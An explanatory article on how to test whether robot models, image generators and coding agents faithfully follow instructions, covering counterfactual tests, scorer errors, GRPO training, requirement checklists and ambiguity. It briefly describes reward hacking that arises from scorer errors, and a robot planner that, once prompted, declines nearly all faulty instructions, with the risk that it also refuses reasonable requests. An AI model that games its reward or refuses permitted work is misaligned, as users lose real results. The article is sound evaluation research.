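# Measuring whether instructions survive translation into actions, images and code

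## How an instruction becomes an action, an image or a program

Given an instruction in words, a robot model returns arm movements, an image generator returns a picture, and a coding agent returns a changed program. Testing whether these systems follow instructions therefore requires comparing a sentence with a different kind of thing. Researchers in robotics, image generation and software engineering have each developed their own methods for doing this, but they keep running into the same faults.

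*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested robot models on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. One task is "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket". When the researchers left the scene unchanged but asked for the butter, which was on the same table, the arm still picked up the alphabet soup. They also asked for tomato sauce, salad dressing and milk. In nearly every run they examined, the arm carried out the task it had learned for that scene, and success on the new requests fell almost to zero. OpenVLA-OFT, the model that fell furthest, completes 97.1% of the original LIBERO tasks, a score that would suggest, on its own, that it understands the instructions. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) still reports drops of at least 42 percentage points in newer models when the task or the object positions change.

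### Intent, instruction, output and effect

A person's intent, their instruction, the system's output and its effect can all differ. The intent is what the person wanted, including what they left unsaid. The instruction is the words the system receives. The output is what the system produces, such as motor commands, pixels or edited files. The effect is what the output changes in the world. Faithfulness is how far the result does what the person asked, and it can fail at any step from intent to effect.

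In the soup case, the instruction was clear and the output did not match it. A mismatch can also arise earlier, between intent and instruction, because people leave most of what they want unsaid. *APE* (2026) describes the bottleneck in image generation as moving from producing plausible pictures to interpreting underspecified requests. Many image generators now use a rewriting model to fill in the missing detail before the image is generated, and the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes how one was trained. The team had a language model remove things like lighting, texture and background from detailed image descriptions, then trained the rewriter to restore them. Because many detailed descriptions shrink to the same short prompt, the rewriter learns to produce a likely completion, which may not be the one the user had in mind.

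An output can also fail to have its intended effect. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports a test in which a robot arm performed the whole grasping motion after a bottle of salad dressing had been removed from the table, closing on air where the bottle usually stood. Similarly, a coding agent's closing message may announce a new file that does not exist. For robots, *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) counts separately how often the gripper touches the object named in the instruction and how often the robot finishes the task.

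Faithfulness also differs from quality, which is how well made the result is. *ORCA* (Hemmat, Sanian and colleagues, 2026) lists typical failures of image generators: a green fox when the prompt asked for a red one, a cat on the mat instead of beside it, two apples instead of three. Each object is crisp and well formed, but the image doesn't match the prompt. A program can fail in the same way. If someone asks for a function that returns the median of a list, an agent might write a fast, tidy, well-documented function that returns the mean. For the list 2, 3, 10, it returns 5 instead of 3. Developers who train on both properties tend to score them separately, because in a combined score a gain in quality could hide a loss in faithfulness. The Qwen Team, for example, uses one model to score an image's beauty and another to penalise images that omit or contradict what the prompt specified.

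### Where three kinds of system lose the request

A text-to-image model often starts by expanding the user's prompt with a rewriter. *Wan-Image* (2026) expands it to between 400 and 600 tokens (words or pieces of words). A text encoder turns the expanded prompt into lists of numbers, and a small network called an adapter converts these into the form that the image network uses. The image network, a diffusion model, starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the converted text, and a decoder turns the result into pixels. Any of these steps can lose or distort part of the instruction. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) warns that rewriters invent details that drift from what the user wanted. The text encoder CLIP, which many generators use, captures which concepts a caption mentions but not which attribute belongs to which object. Some developers added a second encoder, T5, that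 does preserve this structure, yet the errors persist. Hemmat and colleagues conclude that the information is present but that the image network never learns in training to connect it to the layout of the picture.

Their experiments used models of at most 458 million parameters, so the diagnosis is less certain for large commercial generators, but a larger project supports it. In *i1*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) kept their test model's text encoder fixed and gave it a bigger adapter, which raised the score for rendering long text inside images from 0.211 to 0.414. The encoder's output evidently contained information that the smaller adapter had not passed on. Prompt length can also affect results. A model that Zeng and colleagues trained only on long captions scored 0.17 on GenEval, a benchmark with short prompts. Repeating each prompt 12 times, which adds no information, raised the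 score to 0.49, and having a language model expand the prompts raised it to 0.73.

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements, without separate modules for perception and control. Sui, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *From Grounding to Manipulation*, distinguish models that generate the movement token by token, as a language model writes a sentence, from models that start with a noisy movement and remove the noise, as an image generator does. The robot typically performs a short stretch of movement, then the model runs again with new images and the same instruction. Fang and colleagues attribute much of the failure to the training data. Demonstrations usually cover only a few tasks per scene, so a model can predict what to do from the scene alone and gains little from the words. They also suspect that the input contains too few language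 tokens relative to image tokens, with a few dozen of the former and hundreds or thousands of the latter.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, traced the words through one model of the denoising kind, π0.5, and found two routes from instruction to movement. On the first, the object's name influences how the network processes the image, and the movement then draws on the image; this route can find the object where it stands now. The second runs straight from the words to the movement and pulls the arm towards the place where the object stood in training. The researchers moved the target object in 200 simulated episodes and blocked one route at a time:

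| Condition | Episodes in which the gripper closed on the moved object |
|---|---|
| Both routes open | 29 of 200 |
| Route through the image blocked | 0 of 200 |
| Direct route blocked | 64 of 200 |

So π0.5 could often locate the object even when the arm went elsewhere. Ordinary tests don't reveal this fault because both routes lead to the same spot in the original scenes, where the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route blocked. π0, an earlier model from the same family, showed a different fault. Blocking either route produced no reaches to the moved object, and the internal signal that should follow a named object did not.

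A coding agent is a language model run in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop for OpenAI's agent Codex. The software around the model assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, rules about file access, the working directory and finally the user's message. The model responds with either a final message or a request to use a tool, for example to run a shell command. The software runs the tool, appends the result and queries the model again, possibly hundreds of times for a single request. The user's words become a few lines in a growing text, and the model can accept only a limited amount of text. Near the limit, the software replaces the history with a summary, a step known as compaction.

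Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context Compaction Theory* that the model no longer receives anything the summary omits, and each later summary builds on the one before. They placed 15,000 items in the context of Anthropic's compaction service, told it that the summary would be used only to answer whether a given item was on the list, and got answers close to random guessing. Keeping 15,000 arbitrary items is much harder than keeping one request, but a remark such as "leave the database alone", typed two hours earlier, is also one item among thousands. The agent in *AutoCompact* (2026) keeps the text of the original task unchanged through every summary, which protects the first request, but later corrections presumably survive only if the summary includes them. *TraceLab* (2026) found at least one compaction in only 9.7% of recorded coding sessions, but those sessions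 averaged 3.7 compactions each, so the risk is concentrated in long jobs.

### What a scorer can check, and how it goes wrong

A scorer is the person, program test, object detector or other model that assigns the score. What it can do depends on the medium. Programs are the easiest to score because a scorer can run them repeatedly on any chosen inputs, in a fresh copy of the environment each time. Images can't be tested this way, so a person or a model has to inspect them. All three benchmarks that guided the design of i1 use vision-language models for this, which take images and text as input and produce text.

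Trials on real robots are slow, and someone has to put the objects back after each attempt. Sui and colleagues steered an arm by remote control through 163 demonstrations to teach one task, picking up a screwdriver. Simulators reset themselves, which let Fei and colleagues assemble a benchmark of 10,030 test tasks. However, Sui and colleagues saw performance drop significantly between simulation and real robots.

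Any scorer can pass a result that breaks the instruction (a false acceptance) or fail one that follows it (a false rejection). Both errors can happen even when the scorer can run the program. If the only test for the median function uses the list 1, 2, 3, the function that returns the mean passes, because both answers are 2. If another test requires an exact error message that nobody specified, a correct function that words the message differently fails.

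Reducing false acceptances often increases false rejections, and vice versa. Zhang and colleagues first counted 42 reaches to the moved object in 200 episodes. In two of their five tasks, however, the object's new position was also the training position of another object, so the arm might have been repeating a movement learned in training. Excluding those cases left the 29 reaches in the table above. The stricter count guards against false acceptances, but it may well have excluded some real successes.

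Even modest error rates distort a score when most results are bad. If 20 of 100 results follow the instruction and a scorer misjudges 10% of the good results and 10% of the bad ones, it passes 18 good results and 8 bad ones. The reported success rate is then 26% instead of 20%, and nearly a third of the results that pass are bad.

### Training on the score

Once a scorer exists, developers can use it to train a system through reinforcement learning. The system makes attempts, the scorer gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes highly rewarded attempts more likely. When training on demonstrations, the system instead learns to copy supplied examples.

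A reward of 0.7 means little alone, since it may be excellent for a hard instruction and poor for an easy one. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that began with language models and has spread to images and robots, gets around this by comparing several attempts at the same instruction. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, give the formula for the group-relative advantage of attempt *i*:

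advantage of *i* = (reward of *i* − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose four attempts at one prompt score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5. The mean is 0.65, so the differences from the mean are 0.25, 0.05, −0.15 and −0.15. The average of their squares is 0.0275, and the square root of that, the standard deviation, is about 0.166. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives advantages of about 1.5, 0.3, −0.9 and −0.9. Training then makes the first attempt much more likely, the second slightly more likely and the other two less likely. A cap limits how much a single update can gain from shifting any attempt's probability.

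The method needs attempts that differ. If all four earn the same reward, every difference from the mean is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Training for RIPT-VLA, a robot model that Fei and colleagues tested, uses a related comparison and discards such groups. Image generators usually follow a fixed path from the starting noise, so Flow-GRPO, the version of the method for images, adds randomness along the way, as Liu and colleagues describe. Often the reward comes only at the end, as in *AutoCompact*, which trains a whole session of decisions on the task's final success or failure.

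Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. Rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 give the first attempt an advantage of about 1.7. This is more than the clear winner received in the example above, even if the extra 0.01 is only noise in the scorer.

A scorer that overrates every attempt by the same amount does no harm here, since adding the same amount to all four rewards changes no advantage. The harm comes from overrating only some attempts. Suppose the fourth attempt in the first example breaks the instruction and the scorer wrongly gives it 0.9 instead of 0.5. The advantages become about 0.9, −0.3, −1.5 and 0.9. Training now promotes the bad attempt exactly as strongly as the best one, and mildly discourages the decent attempt that earned 0.7, which it had mildly encouraged before. Repeated over many updates, such errors lead to reward hacking, in which the reward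 rises without any improvement in what it was meant to measure.

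## Turning an instruction into requirements that can be checked

When a scorer judges a whole instruction and the answer is "no", the developer doesn't learn which part went wrong. Most scoring methods therefore split the instruction into requirements and judge each one. *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) sets out four rules for splitting an image prompt into questions. Each question should cover one fact. "Is there a blue motorcycle?" covers two, so a "no" could mean that the motorcycle is missing or that it is the wrong colour. Together, the questions should cover everything in the prompt and nothing else. No two should cover the same fact, since asking both "is there a motorcycle?" and "what type of vehicle is this?" counts the motorcycle twice. The list should also record which questions make sense only if the answer to another is yes.

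Cho and colleagues automated this work with a language model, which lists the facts in a prompt (objects, attributes, relations and global features such as lighting), turns each into a yes-or-no question and then notes which questions depend on others. Experts compared the questions for 30 prompts with lists of facts written by people. The questions covered every fact on those lists, and 92.2% of the questions matched a listed fact. Some mismatches came from details that a picture cannot show. For example, one prompt described giraffes "in their enclosure", and the model produced a question about whether the enclosure belonged to the giraffes.

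### Three instructions worked through

Objects, counts, attributes and relations cover most image prompts. Instructions to robots and coding agents often also name things to leave alone, and conditions under which to act. These three instructions have the same structure:

- **Image editor:** "Add two red mugs to the left of the teapot, and leave the teapot as it is."
- **Robot:** "Put two red mugs to the left of the teapot, and don't move the teapot."
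- **Coding agent:** "Add two date columns to the right of the name column in the export, and leave the import script alone."

| Requirement | Image editor | Robot | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | The picture has new mugs | The robot has put down mugs | The export has new columns |
| Count | Exactly two | Exactly two | Exactly two |
| Attribute | Both are red | Both are red | Both hold dates |
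| Relation | Both stand left of the teapot | Both stand left of the teapot | Both come right of the name column |
| Leave alone | The teapot looks the same | The teapot stayed put throughout | The import script is identical |

Filling in the table means deciding how to interpret ambiguous instructions. If the picture already has a red mug, the scorer has to decide whether it counts towards the two. "Left" could mean the robot's left or the user's, which are opposite when they face each other. "To the right of the name column" could mean directly next to it or anywhere further along. Sensible scorers could disagree on any of these, so it is best to settle them before looking at results.

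The last row needs different evidence in each medium. For the import script, comparing the file before and after is enough. An image editor may redraw the whole picture, which can change the teapot's pixels slightly even in a good edit, so the scorer has to allow for small differences. A robot could pick up the teapot and put it back in the same place. A photograph taken at the end would not show that, so the scorer has to check the whole run.

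An instruction with a condition needs more than one test. A robot whose instruction begins "if the table is clear" can ignore that condition and still do the right thing whenever the table is clear. Only a test with a cluttered table can show that the robot ignored the condition.

A list of requirements made from the words of the instruction also misses anything the system adds unasked. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) measures such additions separately for images by having a vision-language model answer four yes-or-no questions about unrequested visual styles for every test image, whatever the prompt. A similar check for a robot would be whether anything else on the table fell over.

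### Requirements that depend on others

A question about a mug's colour has no valid answer if the image contains no mug, but a vision-language model will often answer it anyway. Cho and colleagues saw models reply that an image contained no motorcycle and then that the motorcycle was blue. Their method skips every question that depends on a failed one. *FIHA* (2024), which tests whether vision-language models describe things that aren't in an image, marks the dependent questions as wrong instead.

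Whether skipped questions count as failures can change a score a lot. One of Cho and colleagues' examples, "a blue motorcycle parked by paint chipped doors", gives five requirements: a motorcycle, its colour, the doors, their chipped paint, and the motorcycle's position by the doors. If an image shows the chipped doors but no motorcycle, the questions about the motorcycle's colour and position are skipped. The image scores 67% (two out of three) if skipped questions are left out of the average, and 40% (two out of five) if they count as failures. An image that gets only the motorcycle's colour wrong scores 80% either way, because no questions are skipped.

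Skipping the dependent requirements is better for diagnosis, because the colour score then covers only images that contain the object. For an overall score, counting the dependent requirements as failures is closer to what the user experienced. If someone asks for a blue motorcycle by the doors and the image has no motorcycle, theColour and position they asked for are missing too.

The "leave alone" requirements in the table don't depend on the new objects. A robot that never moves leaves the teapot in place, so it meets one of the five requirements and scores 20%.

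### Partial and full compliance

People who give an instruction with five parts usually want all five done. A coding agent that adds both columns correctly but rewrites the import script scores 80% for meeting four of the five parts, even though it changed the one thing the user had told it not to change.

Averages also hide how quickly small failure rates add up. Suppose an instruction has ten requirements and the system meets each one 90% of the time. If failures are independent, the chance of meeting all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. To get the whole instruction right 90% of the time, it would have to meet each one about 99% of the time. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap for real image generators, with highest scores of 85.3% on individual requirements and 35.8% on whole prompts.

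Requirements are independent if failing one doesn't change the chance of failing another. Often they aren't independent, because their failures share a cause. If a mug is missing, the requirements for its colour and position fail too, so failures are concentrated in fewer results and more results are fully correct. In the extreme case, all ten requirements fail together in 10% of results, and the other 90% are fully correct.

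Failures can also be mutually exclusive. A system that always breaks exactly one of the ten requirements, each equally often, meets each requirement 90% of the time but never gets a whole instruction right. An average of 90% is therefore compatible with any rate of full compliance from 0% to 90%, and the only way to find the true rate is by counting the instructions for which every requirement was met.

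Full compliance also depends on how difficulty varies across instructions. If the system meets every requirement in the easier half of the instructions and each requirement in the harder half 80% of the time, the average is again 90%. If failures within each instruction are independent, full compliance is then about 55%.

Some scorers return a probability for each requirement instead of a yes or no. Kamath and colleagues combine these with either the ordinary average or the geometric mean, which for ten requirements is the tenth root of their product. If nine requirements have a probability of 0.99 and the tenth has 0.05, the average is 0.90, the geometric mean is 0.73 and the product is 0.05. The geometric mean penalises the failure more than the average does, but 0.73 is still a high score for a picture that almost certainly breaks the prompt.

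Partial scores are useful in training. If a weak model never meets all ten requirements, an all-or-nothing reward gives every attempt 0, so GRPO has no training signal. One compromise is to give partial credit for what the system should add, but set the whole reward to 0 if it changes anything it was supposed to leave alone.

### Instructions with more than one reading

Splitting an instruction into parts doesn't help if one of the parts is ambiguous. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. For the list [1,2,3,2,4], this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1,2,3,4], or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1,3,4]. According to Lahiri, a language model will typically write a program for the first reading, and a user who meant the second may not notice.

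Lahiri uses the term intent formalization for automatically translating what someone informally wants into specifications that a machine can check. The simplest specification is a test, which pairs an input with its expected output. A contract states a property that every output must have. For the second reading of "remove duplicates", the contract would require the result to contain exactly the numbers that occur once in the input. Some programming languages let a verifier prove that a program satisfies its contract for all possible inputs.

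A single well-chosen test is enough to separate the two readings, but it has to use the right input. Both programs return [1,2,3] for [1,2,3], so a user who checks that case learns nothing. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe a system called TiCoder that looks for informative inputs and asks the user about them. A language model first writes a batch of candidate programs and a batch of tests. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate and ranks the tests by how evenly they divide the candidates:

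score of a test = size of the smaller group / size of the larger group

Here the two groups are the candidates that pass the test and those that fail it. Suppose three of five candidates keep one copy of each number and two remove every copy of a repeated number. A test that all five pass scores 0. The test "[1,2,3,2,4] gives [1,2,3,4]" scores 2/3 because three candidates pass it and two fail, so TiCoder asks the user about it. TiCoder discards the two that fail if the user says the test should pass, and the other three if the user says it should fail. An even split is best because either answer then removes half the candidates.

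Fakhoury and colleagues tried this with 15 programmers, nine from academia and six from industry. For each of three small Python tasks, participants had to say which of five generated programs, if any, was correct. One program per task was correct. When participants saw all five programs, they judged correctly 40% of the time. When TiCoder first asked them whether two tests should pass or fail, and removed the programs that contradicted their answers, they judged correctly 84% of the time. They also reported less mental effort with TiCoder and took no longer.

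A third version asked participants to type in the expected output. They judged correctly 64% of the time, which was not significantly better than without TiCoder. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. Every participant who was shown the claim that the answer for [1,2,4,6] is 0 correctly accepted it, but half of those asked to supply the answer wrote 3. A mistake like this makes TiCoder discard every correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues conclude that users need the option to skip a question.

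The study was small, and its conditions favoured TiCoder. The researchers made sure one of the five programs was correct and picked tests that would catch at least one of the wrong ones. Participants were also interpreting a request someone else had written, so the study measured whether they could recognise a correct program more than whether they could express their own intent.

TiCoder also misses some ambiguities, because it finds them only where the candidate programs disagree. If the language model writes five programs that all keep one copy of each number, no test will separate them, and a user who meant the other reading won't be asked about it. Generating more varied candidates helps, but Lahiri notes that this takes a lot of computation for large pieces of code.

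### Checking the specification itself

A specification can be wrong too. Lahiri recommends judging whether it is sound, meaning it doesn't reject valid programs, and complete, meaning it does reject incorrect ones.

One can estimate a specification's soundness and completeness before anyone writes the program, using pairs of inputs and correct outputs. To test soundness, one checks that the specification accepts every correct pair. To test completeness, one makes the outputs wrong and measures the fraction of altered pairs that the specification rejects.

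Lahiri's example is a specification for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. A language model wrote it, and expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". It has two clauses:

1. Every element of the result is in both input lists.
2. The result contains no duplicates.

For the inputs [1,2,3] and [2,3,4], the specification accepts the correct result, [2,3], but it also accepts an empty list. An empty list has no elements that could break the first clause and no duplicates that could break the second, so a program that always returned one would satisfy the specification for every input. To correct this, the first clause must also require every element that appears in both inputs to be in the result.

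The completeness measure would detect this flaw if some of the altered outputs leave out elements. Of four wrong results for the same inputs, [], [2], [2,3,4] and [2,2,3], the original specification rejects only the last two, so its completeness is 50%. The corrected one rejects all four. If all the alterations had added elements, the original would have scored 100%. Lahiri therefore stresses that the alterations should resemble mistakes that people and AI systems make.

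Requirements for images and robots can have the same flaw. A picture without any mugs satisfies "every mug is red", and a robot that stays still satisfies "don't spill the tea". The remedy is again to add a requirement, in these cases that the picture contains mugs or that the robot pours the tea.

### Instructions that nobody could carry out

Some instructions have no correct result, such as the request for the salad dressing that was no longer on the table. For *RationalVLA*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a set of more than 14,000 faulty instructions for a simulated robot arm. They made many of these by changing a word in a feasible instruction, so that "go push the blue block" becomes "go push the orange block" in a scene without an orange block. Other instructions are unsafe, beyond the arm's range of motion or nonsensical. Their model learns to produce either a special token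 that starts a movement or one that rejects the instruction.

In their test, each sequence of tasks opens with a faulty instruction, and the success rate counts only the feasible tasks that follow. This measures a practical harm of blind obedience, since a robot that tries to push a nonexistent block may disturb the objects it needs next.

When a robot only rejects an instruction, the user doesn't learn what to do instead. In *Do What?*, Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) trained a robot model to detect when an instruction refers to something absent, say so and suggest a plausible alternative. Their method, Instruct-Verify-and-Act, improved detection of such instructions by 58.89% over the baselines they compared, and successful responses to them by 27.89%. The smaller gain in responses is unsurprising, because noticing that something is missing is easier than working out what the user would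 accept in its place.

In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of faulty instructions. Their eight categories include references to objects that aren't there, requests that fit several objects ("move the wooden block"), missing information ("move that over there"), personal preferences ("hand me my favorite drink") and contradictions, such as a request to hand over a block without touching it. They gave 6,069 such instructions, each with a photograph, to six vision-language models that write plans for robots. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, declined to act or asked for clarification in 39.0% of cases. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model made for planning robot actions, did so in 16.5%.

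The models handled ambiguity worst. Across all six, the rate was 41.3% when the named object was missing and only 2.6% when several objects fitted the description. When the researchers sorted GPT 5.4's failures, the most common was picking one of the plausible targets without asking. More reasoning worsened the models' performance, possibly because it gave them more opportunity to construct a workaround.

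After the researchers told Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 explicitly that it could decline, and gave it examples, the share of instructions it declined rose from 18.2% to 93.6% on a subset of 1,000. However, the benchmark contains no instructions that the planner should carry out, so a planner that declined everything would score 100%. We therefore can't tell from this result how many reasonable requests the planner would also decline with the new prompt.

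*VLN-NF* (2026) has a simulated robot search a building for an object that may not be there. One photograph can't establish that the object is absent, so the robot has to explore before it concludes that it isn't there. Simply adding a "not found" action to an existing model could make the robot give up too early.

An instruction's premise can also be false when a robot normally carries out that instruction well. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) uses matched runs to test whether the robot then still acts as if the premise were true. Success or failure alone is not enough to tell, because a robot that fails to deliver a missing bottle may have noticed that the bottle was missing, or it may have tried to grasp it anyway.

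### Asking, guessing and refusing

When an instruction leaves something open, the system can ask, guess or refuse. A simple model shows how the costs compare. Let *p* be the probability that a guess is right, *L* the cost of acting on the wrong reading, *q* the cost of asking a question and *e* the probability that the user's answer is itself mistaken. Then:

expected cost of guessing = (1 − *p*) × *L*

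expected cost of asking = *q* + *e* × *L*

Refusing costs whatever the task was worth to the user, plus the time it takes them to rephrase it.

Suppose a wrong picture wastes one minute of a user's time, a question takes half a minute, and a guess is right 70% of the time. Guessing wastes 0.3 minutes on average, so it is better than asking even if the user always answers correctly. If a coding agent's mistake would take an hour to find and undo, guessing wastes 6 minutes on average even if the guess is right 90% of the time. Asking takes an average of 1.7 minutes, including the time to fix mistakes, if the user answers wrongly 2% of the time. But if users answer wrongly half the time, as they did when they had to supply the output for [1,2,4,6], asking takes over 30 minutes on average and guessing is better. Whether asking saves time therefore depends on whether the question is worded so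 that users can answer it correctly.

Questions to the user also add up. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), an earlier paper on TiCoder, reports that the system needed an average of 1.7 questions on one benchmark and 1.5 on another to reach a test that matched the user's intent. That is a small number for one function, but a long coding job may involve hundreds of small decisions. In practice, agents mostly guess. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 real coding sessions for *SWE-chat* and found that agents rarely stop to ask for clarification, while users push back in 45.7% of their turns.

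Prompt rewriting is systematic guessing, since the rewriter settles the open details without consulting the user. This is reasonable because a wrong picture does little harm, and all six models that Kamath and colleagues tested with rewriting met more of their prompts in full than they did without it.

The scorer, however, should compare the image with the original prompt, as Kamath and colleagues do, because a rewriter can drop requirements and add new ones. Suppose it turns "two red mugs to the left of a teapot" into "two crimson mugs beside a teapot on an oak table in morning light". Scored against the rewritten prompt, an image could pass with the mugs on the right of the teapot, and an image with the mugs correctly on the left would fail if the table were steel.

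A benchmark that tests whether a system asks, guesses or refuses at the right times needs clear instructions as well as faulty ones, so that it can penalize needless questions and refusals. It also needs a rule for ambiguous instructions. If it asks for a program to "remove duplicates" and its hidden tests accept only [1,3,4], a system that chose the other reading fails for reasons that have little to do with how well it follows instructions. The designers can reword the request, accept both results, or let the system ask a simulated user which one is wanted.

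## Choosing test instructions the system would not have carried out anyway

Success on a test is evidence that a system followed an instruction only if it would have done something else without that instruction. The robot arm that kept picking up the alphabet soup, whatever the researchers asked for, would have passed any test that asked for soup. The same problem arises when an image generator is asked for a yellow banana, since it would have made the banana yellow anyway, and when a coding agent is given a rule to run tests that it would have run without the rule.

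A system's default behaviour is what it does without the instruction. Testers can check whether a result is more than default behaviour by withholding the instruction, swapping it for a different one that is feasible in the same scene (a counterfactual instruction), or rewording it without changing its meaning. If the system uses the instruction, withholding or swapping it should change the result, but rewording it should not.

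### Withholding the instruction

Fang and colleagues ran three robot models on LIBERO with the usual instructions and then with none:

| Model | Success with instructions | Success without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 28.0 points |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 45.2 points |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 75.7 points |

The model with the highest score depends least on the instructions. Dividing the difference by the score with instructions gives 29% for OpenVLA-OFT, 47% for π0.5 and 80% for π0, which reverses their usual ranking. Three models are too few to establish a general trade-off, but they show that a higher LIBERO score doesn't necessarily mean better instruction following.

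The averages also combine very different results from LIBERO's four suites of ten tasks. In the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 98.4% of the time with instructions and 98.2% without, because the scene shows which object to fetch. In the Goal suite, all ten tasks start from the same scene, so only the instruction identifies the task. Without instructions, success there fell from 97.9% to 10.0%, which is what a robot would score by always doing the same task.

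No model could reach 97.9% on the Goal suite while ignoring language. This qualifies Fei and colleagues' conclusion that robot models tend to ignore language completely, and the finding in *LIBERO-PRO* that the models' outputs stay the same even when the instruction is a string of meaningless tokens. Both claims fit the results on the Object suite.

### Withholding one rule from a coding agent

In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) withheld and scored rules individually, because a coding agent works under many rules at once and withholding all of them would not show which ones had an effect. They collected 642 rules, starting from a survey of the instruction files that public software projects provide for contributors and agents. A rule might require a short summary at the end of the job or forbid leaving cache files behind.

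From these rules they built 60 coding jobs, each a conversation of several turns with 25 to 35 rules in force. They spread the rules across the places where an agent finds instructions: the developer's system prompt, the project's files, the descriptions of tools and skills (reusable procedures), and the user's messages. A scorer marked each rule as passed, failed or not applicable. Some rules never applied, but a typical job still produced 10 to 27 verdicts.

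To observe the defaults, the researchers ran the tasks on nine models with the rule in question left out. When at least five models agreed, they recorded that behaviour as the default. They call a rule "against-prior" if it opposes the default, and 282 of the 642 rules (44%) have that label. Another 115 match the default and 245 are neutral. The main measure is:

against-prior accuracy = passes on against-prior rules / (passes + failures on against-prior rules)

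Ordinary accuracy is the fraction of verdicts an agent passes across all rules. If an agent passes 80 of 100 verdicts, including 35 of the 50 on against-prior rules, its ordinary accuracy is 80% and its against-prior accuracy is 70%.

Huang and colleagues tested 12 models, running every job three times. These five include the largest and smallest gaps:

| Model | Accuracy | Against-prior accuracy | Gap |
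|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.9% | 78.6% | 7.3 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 77.0% | 6.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.5% | 78.5% | 4.0 points |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.8% | 75.2% | 3.6 points |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 73.6% | 66.1% | 7.4 points |

All 12 models did worse on against-prior rules, by 5.8 points on average. The ranking changed only slightly. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed first, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved ahead of GPT-5.5.

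The gap understates the difference in accuracy between against-prior rules and other rules, because ordinary accuracy includes both. In the example of 100 verdicts, the gap is 10 points, but the agent passed 90% of the other rules and 70% of the against-prior ones, a difference of 20 points. In Harness-IF, against-prior rules supply 19,449 of the 37,616 verdicts, or 52%, so the average difference is about 5.8 / 0.48, or 12 points.

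Even so, these agents followed between 66% and 79% of the rules that opposed the usual default, so they clearly use their instructions. The default labels are only approximate, however. Runs without the rule determined the default for 287 rules, and the remaining labels come from earlier human judgement or have no recorded origin. A default shared by five of nine models may also differ from that of the model being tested.

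Uneven mixes of rules can distort other comparisons too. Agents followed 83.1% of the rules in tool descriptions but only 54.5% of those in user messages. The mix of rules may explain this gap better than neglect of the user, because every scored rule in the user messages was against-prior, meaning it went against the agents' default behavior, while the rules placed elsewhere were a mixture.

A larger uncertainty comes from the scorer. A language model, GPT-5.2, took part in about 87% of the verdicts. When Claude Opus 4.7 rejudged a sample, the two models agreed on only 62.1% of the 116 comparable verdicts (Cohen's kappa was 0.163, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Changing the judge lowered one model's pass rate by 40 points and raised two others' by 33, so the exact percentages and small differences in rank mean little. The direction of the gap is more certain. In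 the 5,013 verdicts from program checks alone, all 12 models again did worse on against-prior rules, by 13.1 points on average, although that subset contains a different mix of rules.

Huang and colleagues also tested conflicting instructions. In 916 runs with nine older models, they put two incompatible rules in different places, then swapped them so that neither rule had an advantage. The models followed system prompts, project files and user messages about equally often, so a user who contradicts a project file can't count on being obeyed. They usually followed all three over tool descriptions, and they followed skill descriptions least. The models weren't simply obeying whatever came latest in the prompt, because the user's message would then have ranked first on its own. This ordering comes from just four pairs of conflicting style rules, and only six of the nine models reproduced it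 exactly.

### Swapping the instruction

An empty instruction is unlike what a robot model normally receives, so a failure may only show that strange input disrupts it. A swapped instruction avoids this problem because it is ordinary language. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave robots the instruction for another task in the same suite but kept checking for the original task. Any success then meant that the robot hadn't needed the right instruction. They summarise the result as:

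language share = (success with the right instruction − success with the wrong one) / success with the right instruction

OpenVLA-OFT completed 96.8% of the Spatial tasks with the right instruction and 74.4% with the wrong one, so its language share was 22.4 / 96.8, or 23%. The shares varied widely:

| Suite | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97% | 23% | 27% |
| Object | 99% | 2% | 67% |
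| Goal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Long | 100% | 8% | 39% |

OpenVLA is the older and weaker model, with 85.6% success on the Spatial tasks, yet nearly all of its success depended on the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT builds on the same underlying model and training data but also receives images from a wrist camera and readings of the arm's position, so it has more information besides the instruction.

A language share is an upper limit, because a wrong instruction can mislead a robot as well as fail to help it. The swapped instruction should also be feasible. In the Long suite, every swapped instruction involved something that wasn't in the scene, so OpenVLA-OFT's 87.0% success rate there shows that it carried on with the usual task when the instructed one was impossible. In the Object suite, four of the ten swaps named an absent object. Leaving those out hardly changed the result, and OpenVLA-OFT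 still fetched the original object 96.0% of the time.

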